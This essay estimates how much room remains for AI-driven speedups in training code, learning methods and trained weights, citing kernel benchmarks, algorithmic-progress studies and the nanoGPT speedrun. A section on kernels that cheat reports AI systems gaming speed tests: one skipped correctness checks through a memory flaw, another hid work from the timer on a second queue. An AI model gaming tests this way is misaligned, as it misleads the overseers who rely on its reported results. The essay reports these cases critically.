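Python is slow here because at every step it checks each variable's type and looks up how to multiply it. C does this before the program runs. The next gain comes from changing the order of the loops. A processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory in batches, so a program that reads down a column uses only one number from each batch. Reordering the loops makes it read along the rows instead. The slowest of the six possible orders took 17 times as long as the fastest, though all six give the same answer.

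Dividing the work into blocks also reduces memory accesses. The program needs 16.8 million accesses to compute one row of the answer. A block of 64 by 64 entries contains just as many results but needs only about 528,000 accesses, because the program reuses each number it fetches. Vector instructions then let a core multiply several pairs of numbers at once.

All nine versions do the same arithmetic, but they differ in the share of their running time the machine spends on it. At its peak of 836 billion operations a second, the machine would need 0.16 seconds for that arithmetic, so nobody could make the last version more than 2.4 times as fast without doing less arithmetic. The 53,292-fold gain reflects how slow the first version was as much as how fast the last one is.

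Few people who need speed start with the first version. Intel's ready-made mathematics library finished the job in 0.41 seconds, about as fast as Schardl's best code. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from the developers of PyPy, an alternative version of Python, describes a similar comparison on a laptop, in which the common library NumPy was about 3,000 times as fast as plain Python. It warns that Python is completely unsuited to the problem, so the results exaggerate the gap. AI researchers do write in Python, but their Python mostly selects which library kernel the chip runs next. Specialists have already tuned those kernels, so training code starts near the bottom of the table, with the fast versions.

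### Why most software stays slow

In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth repeated the rule that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. It became known as Wirth's law, although he credited it to Reiser and said that such rules could be neither proved nor refuted. He wrote that a text editor from around 1970 needed 8,000 bytes of memory, and that its successors needed a hundred times as much to do much the same job. He blamed vendors who accepted almost any feature customers wanted and, above all, time pressure, which led programmers to fix faults with quick additions. Most of his figures are for memory, so they are weaker evidence that software was needlessly slow than that it was needlessly large.

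For decades, faster chips made up for code that programmers had written for their own convenience, as Leiserson told MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020). That makes sense when computing is cheap relative to programmers, but in AI training computing is the greater expense. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, values each percentage point of chip use recovered across a large fleet at millions of dollars. Companies therefore have good reason to pay people to tune training code, so Wirth's law should apply less to it than to a word processor.

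Compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions, could in principle remove waste without any effort from the programmer, but they have improved slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, checked this by comparing the speed of standard test programs with the compiler's optimizer on and off. The optimizer made ordinary programs 3.3 times as fast on average and scientific ones 8.1 times. Over 45 years of research, those gains average 2.8 and 4.9 per cent a year, while hardware was improving by about 60 per cent a year. The comparison slightly understates the gains from compilers, because Scott's compiler still made some simple improvements with the optimizer off.

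Schardl's optimizer happened to give the same factor of 3.3. Most of the other gains in his table needed someone who understood the machine. An AI that did such work cheaply for every program would speed up software far more than compilers have, but it would help least where people had already done the work by hand.

### How busy the chips are

Engineers measure how well training code uses its chips by model FLOPs utilization, or chip utilization for short. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the calculations the model needs. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as:

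utilization = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more. A model with 8 billion weights needs 48 billion operations per token. If a chip with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second processes 18,750 tokens a second, it does 900 trillion useful operations a second, so its utilization is 40 per cent.

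Perfect code can speed up the same arithmetic on the same chips by at most a factor of 1/*U*, where *U* is the current utilization, so the limit at 40 per cent utilization is 2.5.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Several developers have since published lower figures, including those in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained on NVIDIA's B300 chips; *EngGPT2* (2026), on an open model trained on up to 512 chips; and *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian-first models trained on four chips.

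| Training run | Utilization | Most that perfect code could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, running steadily | 21% | 4.8 times |
| Beam, including slow periods after restarts | 18% | 5.6 times |
| EngGPT2, main training | 21% | 4.8 times |
| EngGPT2, middle phase of training | 8% | 12.5 times |
| Neurograf, smallest model | 12.4% | 8.1 times |
| Average across a group of NVIDIA's own clusters | 20% | 5 times |

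The last row is a two-week average from Pedersen and colleagues, who considered 35 to 50 per cent healthy. Even the company that makes the chips was getting only a fifth of their peak performance. The largest laboratories seldom publish their figures. They have more to gain from tuning than the developer of a small Romanian model, so their main runs are probably nearer to 40 per cent than to 10, but this is a guess.

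The last column overstates how much speed better code could recover, because bad code causes only some of the lost time. Thousands of chips have to exchange results, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the loss from one common way of doing this at 10 to 15 per cent with only 64 chips. When engineers split a model's layers between chips, the later chips wait for the earlier ones, which in its example wastes another 15 to 25 per cent. Some operations move a lot of data for little arithmetic, so their speed is limited by memory. A chip also lowers its clock speed when it gets hot or draws too much power, so it may be unable to sustain its advertised peak. The developers of EngGPT2 accepted their 8 per cent partly because they chose to handle the data in a way that uses the chips inefficiently but helps the model learn.

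Reported figures can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 chips whose reported figure was 54 per cent, among the best in the fleet. Counters on the chips measured only 26 per cent. The software had miscounted the operations that the model's unusual design needed. The first figure implied that perfect code could make the job at most 1.8 times as fast, but the real limit was 3.9 times.

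### What the limit leaves out

The limit of 1/*U* applies to a fixed amount of arithmetic in a fixed number format, and the best-documented way around it is to change the format. Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, but recent chips can multiply 4-bit numbers several times as fast. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so the software has to keep rescaling the numbers to fit, which can cancel the gain in speed.

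*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) presents kernels that do the rescaling as part of the neighbouring steps, and tests them on models with 8 billion weights. A chip that processed 18,800 tokens a second in 16-bit arithmetic reached 37,900 with Hu's fastest 4-bit version, about twice as many. NVIDIA's 4-bit software reached 27,600 on the same hardware, so even the chip maker's code left room for improvement. One of Hu's versions ran at 86 per cent of the peak for 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 44 per cent for the 16-bit run.

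That faster version finished with a training error 2.1 per cent higher than the 16-bit run's. Using NVIDIA's software and leaving the last four blocks of the model in 16-bit cut the gap to 0.9 per cent, but also cut the speedup to a factor of 1.4. A developer might have to train for longer to recover the lost quality, which would use up part of the saving. There is also a limit to how far precision can be reduced, since going from 16 bits to 4 uses two of the four halvings between 16 bits and 1.

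The speed gained by skipping calculations has no such obvious limit. Many recent models, for example, send each token through only some of their weights. But finding out which calculations a model can do without depends more on machine-learning methods than on well-written code.

Utilization figures also don't reflect bugs that waste training without slowing the chips. In October 2024 the software company Unsloth drew attention to a fault in widely used training libraries. When a batch of text was too big for a chip's memory, the libraries cut it into pieces and averaged the error over each piece separately, which gave too much weight to the words in short texts. Models trained this way still learned, so the fault was easy to miss, and the slightly wrong arithmetic counted as useful. An AI that checked every line of a training program against the mathematics might find more such faults. Nobody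 knows how much computing they waste, but a laboratory could find out by fixing them one at a time and retraining small models.

### One kernel in a training run

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of a run that uses it. Amdahl's law, which goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole:

total speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the running time that the part took before it was sped up, and *s* is how many times faster it has become. If a kernel that takes half the running time becomes a thousand times as fast, the other half still takes as long as before, so the whole run becomes slightly less than twice as fast.

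In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each change, and the best versions become the starting point for more proposals. Google used it to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used in Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for dividing the work into blocks, the same idea that gave Schardl a 2.3-fold speedup. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

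Putting those numbers into Amdahl's law gives a *p* of about 5 per cent, so even a kernel that took no time would have made the training run only about 6 per cent faster. A saving of 1 per cent is still worth having on a run that costs many millions of dollars, and Google said the work took days where its engineers would have needed months. An AI system did improve the process that produces its successors, as we would expect if the argument for self-improvement is right. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of this size.

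### Kernels written by AI, and kernels that cheat

AIs have produced larger speedups when optimizing kernels for tests. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made one test program up to 427 times as fast, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that the company equated with forty hours of expert work. This is impressive programming, but like the Python example, it measures improvement over a slow starting point. If a kernel already uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity, using the rest would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

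Some reported speedups were not real. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones. Outside programmers ran one that was supposedly 150 times as fast as the original and found that it was three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which in some cases let a kernel skip the check that its answers were correct.

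A few months later the company DeepReinforce trained a model called CUDA-L1 by rewarding it for faster kernels on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from researchers at Stanford. In 82 of the tasks, the model learned to move work to a second queue on the chip. The timer tracked only the main queue and stopped before the work was finished, so the kernels appeared to be 18 times as fast. DeepReinforce fixed the timing error and published an average speedup of 17.7 times. After further corrections, the average fell to 3.1 times and the median to 1.4.

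Speed is one of the easiest things to measure in AI research, yet the measurements were wrong twice in one year. People found both errors by reading the code or rerunning it. A laboratory that let an AI optimize its training code without such checks could end up with kernels that appeared faster but computed wrong results. It might not notice for some time, because models often learn despite faulty arithmetic.

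Of these figures, the corrected median is probably the best guide to how much faster a typical kernel could run. If every part of a run at 40 per cent utilization became 1.4 times as fast, utilization would rise to 56 per cent, which is above the range that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy. After that, the code could speed up by at most another factor of 1.8.

### How many orders of magnitude

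Perfect code at the same precision would make a run at 40 per cent utilization 2.5 times faster, a gain of 0.4 of an order of magnitude, and a run at 20 per cent five times faster, a gain of 0.7. Hu's 4-bit kernels add another factor of two, or 0.3. The potential gain from 4-bit arithmetic is larger, because its peak speed on NVIDIA's B200 chips is four times the 16-bit peak. Perfect 4-bit code with no loss of quality would make the first run 10 times faster and the second 20 times faster, a gain of 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. No real program gets that close to the peak, so a more realistic gain is about half an order of magnitude for a laboratory that already tunes its code, and perhaps a whole one for a laboratory that doesn't.

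*There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicted that gains from software would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and would meet diminishing returns. An AI could make these gains sooner than people would, and make them again each time a new chip needed new kernels. But rewriting the training code would not make it 62,806 times faster. If AI systems do contain many orders of magnitude of waste, most of it has to be in arithmetic that a better learning method would make unnecessary.

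## How much room is left in learning methods and trained weights

Learning methods have no known limit comparable to a chip's peak speed, so researchers have to estimate how much waste remains from what past improvements saved, how much they can remove from trained models, and how efficiently people learn.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure improvements in learning methods by compute-equivalent gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines this as the computing an old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the computing a new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs three times as much, the gain is 3. To find it, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method, plot performance against computing, and read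 off how much the old method would have needed to match a model trained with the new one.

A sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency is 0.78 orders of magnitude per year (the base-10 logarithm of 6), so training becomes ten times as efficient about every 15 months.

| Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to double | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 243 times |
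| 6 times | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 7,776 times |
| 16 times | 1.20 | 3.0 months | 1 million times |
| 60 times | 1.78 | 2.0 months | 778 million times |

Researchers have published all four rates. The lowest comes from a 2024 study that covered 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so old and new models seldom have a useful test in common. Ho and colleagues used a statistical model to put the abilities of AI models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale. They describe their estimates of efficiency gains as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

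The two highest rates are the ends of a range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing between 2023 and 2025. A commenter objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developer is widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computing. Without those models, the commenter expected a rate close to the older estimates. The objection is that an inefficient baseline exaggerates the improvement, as it does when a speedup is measured from plain Python.

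Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Meta used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, counting six operations per weight for each token. Anthropic therefore trained these far more capable models with less than three times as much computing.

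The largest Claude models may be exceptions, since "most" allows for them to have used more compute, as another reader points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure also covers only the run that produces the model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and laboratories use a lot of it for experiments and for generating training data. They may have used part of the compute they saved in the final run for this earlier work.

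Kaplan's charts also show why a single yearly rate can mislead. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, with an error of 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with an error of 0.876, but scored 137. Measuring progress by pretraining alone would therefore have missed most of what OpenAI gained with o1. These figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article.

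### A few large changes or many small ones

An AI could continue past gains through patience and numbers if they came from thousands of small repairs, but if they came from a few big ideas, it would need to come up with another. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements that language-model developers had adopted over about a decade. Most had small effects that did not vary with scale, and together these improved training efficiency less than tenfold. In its summary, *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, the team attributes 91 per cent of the total gain to two changes when extrapolating to large training runs.

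One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes a text one token at a time and has to compress everything so far into a fixed-size memory. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all earlier ones, and chips can process a whole text at once during training.

The other was a change in how developers divide computing between a larger model and more text. A 2020 study led by Kaplan had favoured larger models. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers were using far too little text and should aim for about 20 tokens per weight. This correction needed no new architecture and hardly any new code. Laboratories had wasted a lot of computing for two years because a rule of thumb was wrong. Tidying the code would not have exposed the mistake, because the code worked as intended.

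The transformer is a strong counterexample to Hanson's view that getting many details right matters more than high-level architecture, because the details turned out to be worth less than one order of magnitude in language models. But the transformer's advantage was small in small models, and it became large only because faster chips and bigger budgets let developers use more computing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers at the frontier gained a factor of tens of thousands from better methods overall, while those who stayed at small scale gained much less.

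This is a problem for an AI that can rewrite its learning method but has to keep the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates it with two formulas. In the usual one, ability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute:

*C* = *A* × *T*

In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough computing to take advantage of them:

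*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *A* and *T* are both 10, *C* is 100 under either formula. If an AI then makes the algorithms a hundred times better, ability rises to 10,000 under the first formula but stays at 100 under the second until somebody buys more chips. The real relationship probably lies somewhere in between. The same appendix also suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were working at ever larger scales. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other methods.

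Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the effect on forecasts is small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old method would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3. If it had tested the new method at the 2025 scale, it might have measured 2.5. A company that compares methods every year includes only one year's growth in computing, so it overstates the gain much less than a study that compares methods ten years apart. The correction is sensible, but Davidson had to guess how companies do the calculation, and asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

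Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining, so their count leaves out reinforcement learning, which may be a third change of similar importance, though even three in a decade is few. An AI that only found small improvements faster than people do would eventually run out of them, and so far they have together been worth less than a factor of ten.

### A training run cut from 45 minutes to 77 seconds

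The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, records how programmers removed waste from one training run step by step. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights until its prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run wins. They all use the same machine, with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The first entry took 45 minutes in May 2024, according to a copy of the rules on ecosyste.ms.

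| Date | Record | Gain since the row above | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | | 1 |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15 times | 15 times |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 1.3 times | 19 times |
| Early June 2026 | 79.7 seconds | 1.8 times | 34 times |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | 1.03 times | 35 times |

The average rate is close to sixfold a year, about the same as Ho and colleagues' estimate for the whole field, but most of the speedup came early. Competitors made the run 15 times as fast in less than eight months. Over the next 17 months they made it another 2.3 times as fast, a rate of about 1.8 times a year.

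*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than ten techniques that the speedrun's participants had combined by the middle of 2025. These include a new learning rule called Muon, 8-bit numbers in the last layer and shorter stretches of earlier text for some layers to use. Some of the techniques make the model learn more from each token, and others make each token faster to process. Training time reflects both effects without separating them, so the 35-fold gain combines algorithmic progress with faster code.

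The starting point was also a new, compact program without old patches. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had written it that year to train a small model. Within months, people still found more than tenfold waste in it.

AI systems now work on these improvements too. Wang (2026) attributes the last row of the table, a 3 per cent cut to the record, to an "AI-for-AI" effort by Recursive SI. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned 19 of the earlier improvements into exercises for AI agents, which receive the previous record-holder's program and have to reproduce the next improvement.

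It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a large laboratory. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many weights as the speedrun model, and a trick that saves ten seconds in a short run may save nothing in a long one. The competitors have also spent two years fitting their methods to one target. On the other hand, a method that helps only large models can't improve a speedrun time, so the competition leaves out the kind of improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable.

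### Why nobody can tidy the weights

A programmer can exempt children from fines by finding the line of code that calculates the fine and changing it. A trained model has no single line to change, because even its knowledge of the capital of France depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other answers. The weights have no names or comments, and their order doesn't show what they do. Researchers can trace some of a model's behaviour to particular groups of weights, but neither they nor an AI can yet read a whole model as a program.

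Trained weights contain a lot of redundancy. One way to find it is pruning, which sets the least useful weights to zero. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh pruned models with about 175 billion weights in a few hours, without retraining. They removed up to 60 per cent of the weights, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. Removing 60 per cent shrinks a model by at most a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 of an order of magnitude. The gain in speed is usually smaller, because chips multiply whole blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros scattered among them.

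Pruning also happens too late to reduce the training needed. In their 2018 work on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that some small image-recognition networks contained a part, often less than a fifth of the whole, that could learn just as well when trained alone from the same starting values. But they had to train the full network first to find out which part it was. The weights that pruning removes may be useful during training and redundant only afterwards.

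In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, which the company Hugging Face released in 2019, was 40 per cent smaller than the model it imitated and kept 97 per cent of that model's performance on a set of language tests. The reduction in size is again less than tenfold, and the developers achieved it by training another model, without editing the weights of the first.

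Comparing models from different years gives much larger numbers. In 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, scored about 69 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Two years later Microsoft's Phi-3-mini matched that score with 3.8 billion weights, 142 times fewer. The reduction in training computation was smaller, about 34 times, because Microsoft used more text. Much of PaLM's waste came from training it on too little text for its size, only 1.4 tokens per weight, which is the mistake the Chinchilla study exposed.

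Although the two models score equally on MMLU, Phi-3-mini does badly on trivia, and Microsoft acknowledged that it is too small to store many facts. Larger models also wrote part of its training text, and the factor of 34 leaves out the computing they used. Still, PaLM plainly had far more weights than it needed for its MMLU score. Matching that score with 3.8 billion weights took better data and a new training run, because no pruning method could have reduced PaLM that far.

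### Four orders of magnitude to human learning

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the remaining room. Davidson and Tom Houlden start from the first AI able to automate all AI research, and suppose that training it takes 10²⁸ operations. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations, or thirty years of a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second. If, once trained, the AI and a human expert get equally good results from the same amount of computing, the AI's training was 10,000 times less efficient than the human's, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. They widen this to between 2 and 6 because both operation counts are uncertain.

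The first number now looks high. If an AI that could replace every researcher needed only the 10²⁶ operations that Kaplan gives as an upper limit for most recent Claude models, the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden point out that progress made before such an AI exists leaves less room for progress afterward.

The brain's computing rate is harder to estimate, because synapses don't do arithmetic and researchers have to decide what counts as an operation. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Davidson and Houlden assume, the gap shrinks by another factor of ten. The comparison also understates the model's efficiency, because the model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages in the same training run. A human AI researcher learns one profession and perhaps two languages, so some of the model's extra computing goes toward learning more subjects.

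Another objection is that the estimate leaves out what evolution contributed to the brain. The human genome can hold at most about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 6,400 times as much space, so genes can't supply anything like a trained model. They could, however, supply an excellent learning method. That method would have taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and an AI would have to find one as good. We know from the brain that efficient learning is possible, but not how much research it would take to achieve it.

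### Up to sixteen in all

Davidson and Houlden then ask how far human learning is from the best possible. They list seven sources of further gains.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| A better balance between the size of the brain and the data it receives | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
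| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high figures gives 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the 14 to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. If the calculation used 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁸ and made no allowance for uncertainty about the brain, the total would be 6 to 12.

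They admit the list involves a fair amount of guesswork. Several of the gains clearly overlap. For example, a perfect textbook is both more relevant and better written. Communication between copies would make a team more productive, but it wouldn't reduce the computing each member needs to learn.

The first row contributes up to 5 of the 14 orders of magnitude, and it relies on applying the Chinchilla rule of 20 pieces of data per weight to the brain. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which Davidson and Houlden treat as weights, so by this rule it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. They suppose that it takes in one piece a second, or about 10⁹ in thirty years, which is far too little for its size. They cite a calculation that a learner with a better balance of weights and data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computing.

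This assumes a lot. If a human lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations, the balanced learner would use about 3 × 10¹⁹. By the usual rules for transformers, it would have around 500 million weights and learn from 10 billion pieces of data. That is about half as many connections as a honeybee has, and about 300 years of experience at one piece of data a second. A learner like this might be able to do AI research, but it seems more likely that a rule fitted to transformers does not hold for brains, or that a second of seeing and hearing contains far more than one piece of data. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different rule, so their range starts at 10.

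Davidson and Houlden's total of sixteen orders of magnitude means that, with the same computing, better methods might give the ability that today's methods would reach only with up to 10¹⁶ times as much. They don't suggest that anyone could train an expert with sixteen orders of magnitude less than 10²⁸ operations, which would be 10¹² operations, or less than a thousandth of a second's work for a recent chip. Nobody can check how today's methods would perform with 10¹⁶ times as much computing. And if the best improvements need larger training runs before they help, as the transformer did, an AI with a fixed supply of chips could reach only some of them.

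The largest past gain that Davidson and Houlden cite is modest by comparison, at 2 orders of magnitude in three years for training a model as good as GPT-2. At its recent pace of sixfold a year, the field would gain 6 orders of magnitude in about 8 years anyway, and 16 would take about 21. How fast an AI could make these gains depends on the returns to research effort, and we can infer little about those returns from the large amount of room left.

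An improvement of two orders of magnitude over today's methods seems well supported, because people learn from far less data than models do and past improvements have more than once produced savings that large. Four orders of magnitude is plausible, but any larger estimate depends on comparisons that nobody knows how to test.

### Whether complexity theory sets a limit

Some critics think mathematics rules out large gains, however clever the AI is. Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems, every known method that guarantees an exact answer takes exponential time, so adding a few elements can double the work. The writer Ramez Naam argued that designing minds is probably like this, or at least that the difficulty grows faster than the intelligence of the mind being designed. If the difficulty rises with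 the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as that team. The successor would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and the self-improvement would die out.

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument in eight steps and attacks most of them. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people and AIs mostly need good answers in ordinary cases. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Similarly, finding the best weights for a network is intractable in the worst case, but training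 routinely finds good ones.

Branwen also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as how well somebody wrote the code. How much a constant speedup helps depends on the problem. Schardl's matrix program became 53,292 times as fast. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, that speedup lets the same machine solve a problem 231 times as big. If the work doubles with every added element, the machine can handle only 16 more elements. So Naam is right that better code and more chips hardly matter for exponential problems that allow no shortcuts. But he gave no proof that designing a better AI is one of them. His square law is a guess about how quickly research gets harder, and that rate has to be measured.

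Branwen listed ways around complexity limits and thought the least important in practice was the chance that a widely believed conjecture was false. One such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. The hypothesis was that any method that always works needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

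The result implies little about running times in practice. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, but the method can still take too long to be usable. Suppose, with invented formulas, that the old method takes 2^(0.4*n*) steps and the new one 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*). For a puzzle with 1,000 variables, the number of steps falls from 2⁴⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many for any computer. If the new exponent were ten times as large, the new method would be faster only for puzzles with more than 33 million variables. Existing programs already solve many industrial puzzles with millions of variables, because those puzzles have structure that the hardest cases lack. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, and so whether 3-SAT has a method whose work grows only as a power of *n*.

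The refutation matters more because it undermines some proofs that faster algorithms are impossible. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that, if the strong version of the hypothesis is true, the attention step of a transformer, which compares every token with the others, must take time that grows with the square of the text's length. The strong version has now been refuted along with the ordinary one, so a much faster way to compute attention may exist, though the refutation doesn't provide one.

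## Replacing a working system instead of patching it

If somebody finds a much faster way to compute attention, laboratories can either fit it into their working software or replace that software with a new system built around it. Software engineers seldom start again, even when the old system is full of shoddy patches and replacing it seems obviously better. Their reasons would still partly apply to an AI.

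### What a new version loses

Suppose the library with the patched fines program orders a new one, and the programmer works from the rules on the library's website. Those rules don't mention that the lock on the staff door opens only for cards beginning with a 9, a fact recorded only in an ugly line of the old program. The new program issues new card numbers, and on the first morning the staff can't get in.

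Users also come to depend on behaviour that nobody intended. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is that once a system has enough users, every observable behaviour will have somebody depending on it. The game SimCity, for example, read from memory that it had already given back. This did no harm on early versions of Windows but would have crashed the game on Windows 95, so Microsoft's programmers added code that recognised SimCity and delayed the reuse of its memory. A programmer who removed that code to simplify the system would have broken a popular game.

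Meanwhile the old system keeps changing. Suppose it has 600 features and its programmers add 10 a month, while a second team copies 30 a month into the replacement:

time to catch up = features to copy / (copying rate − rate of new features)

The team needs 600/(30 − 10) = 30 months, and by then it has copied 900 features. The company could freeze the old system and finish in 20 months, but its users would get no new features until then.

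Teams that replace a system also rarely just copy the old one. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks described a "second-system effect", in which a designer cautiously keeps a first system simple, then puts all the ideas left out of it into the second. For example, OS/360, whose development Brooks had managed at IBM, permanently reserved 26 bytes of scarce memory to get the date right on 31 December in leap years, which an operator could have done by hand. Brooks advised companies to hire a chief designer who had already built at least two systems. He also told them to plan to throw away their first version, but in 1995 he withdrew that advice as too simple and recommended building a system in small steps, keeping it working at each one.

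### Netscape and Windows NT

Netscape, which made the most popular browser of the early web, released version 4 in 1997. In 1998 its engineers gave up on that code and started again around a new layout engine, the part that arranges text and pictures on a page. The company never released a version 5, and version 6 came out in November 2000, slow and full of bugs. In April of that year, Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked on Excel at Microsoft, wrote that Netscape had made "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make" (quoted in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex, 2026).

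Spolsky thought that programmers think old code is a mess because code is harder to read than to write. He argued that many of the odd lines fix bugs that took weeks of real use to find. Danjou, in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, calls these fixes scar tissue, and says that programmers who rewrite the code remove them and then have to make them again. Spolsky also argued that when old code is slow, the cause is usually a few parts, which programmers can rewrite while leaving the rest alone. AI laboratories already do something similar with kernels.

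The rewrite was probably not the only thing that ruined Netscape, because Microsoft was giving its own browser away with Windows. The new code also outlived the company and became the basis of Firefox, which had roughly 30 per cent of the market at its height around 2010. MacCormack and colleagues measured the gain in modularity in this same Mozilla project. The redesign may have been good engineering that took longer than Netscape could wait.

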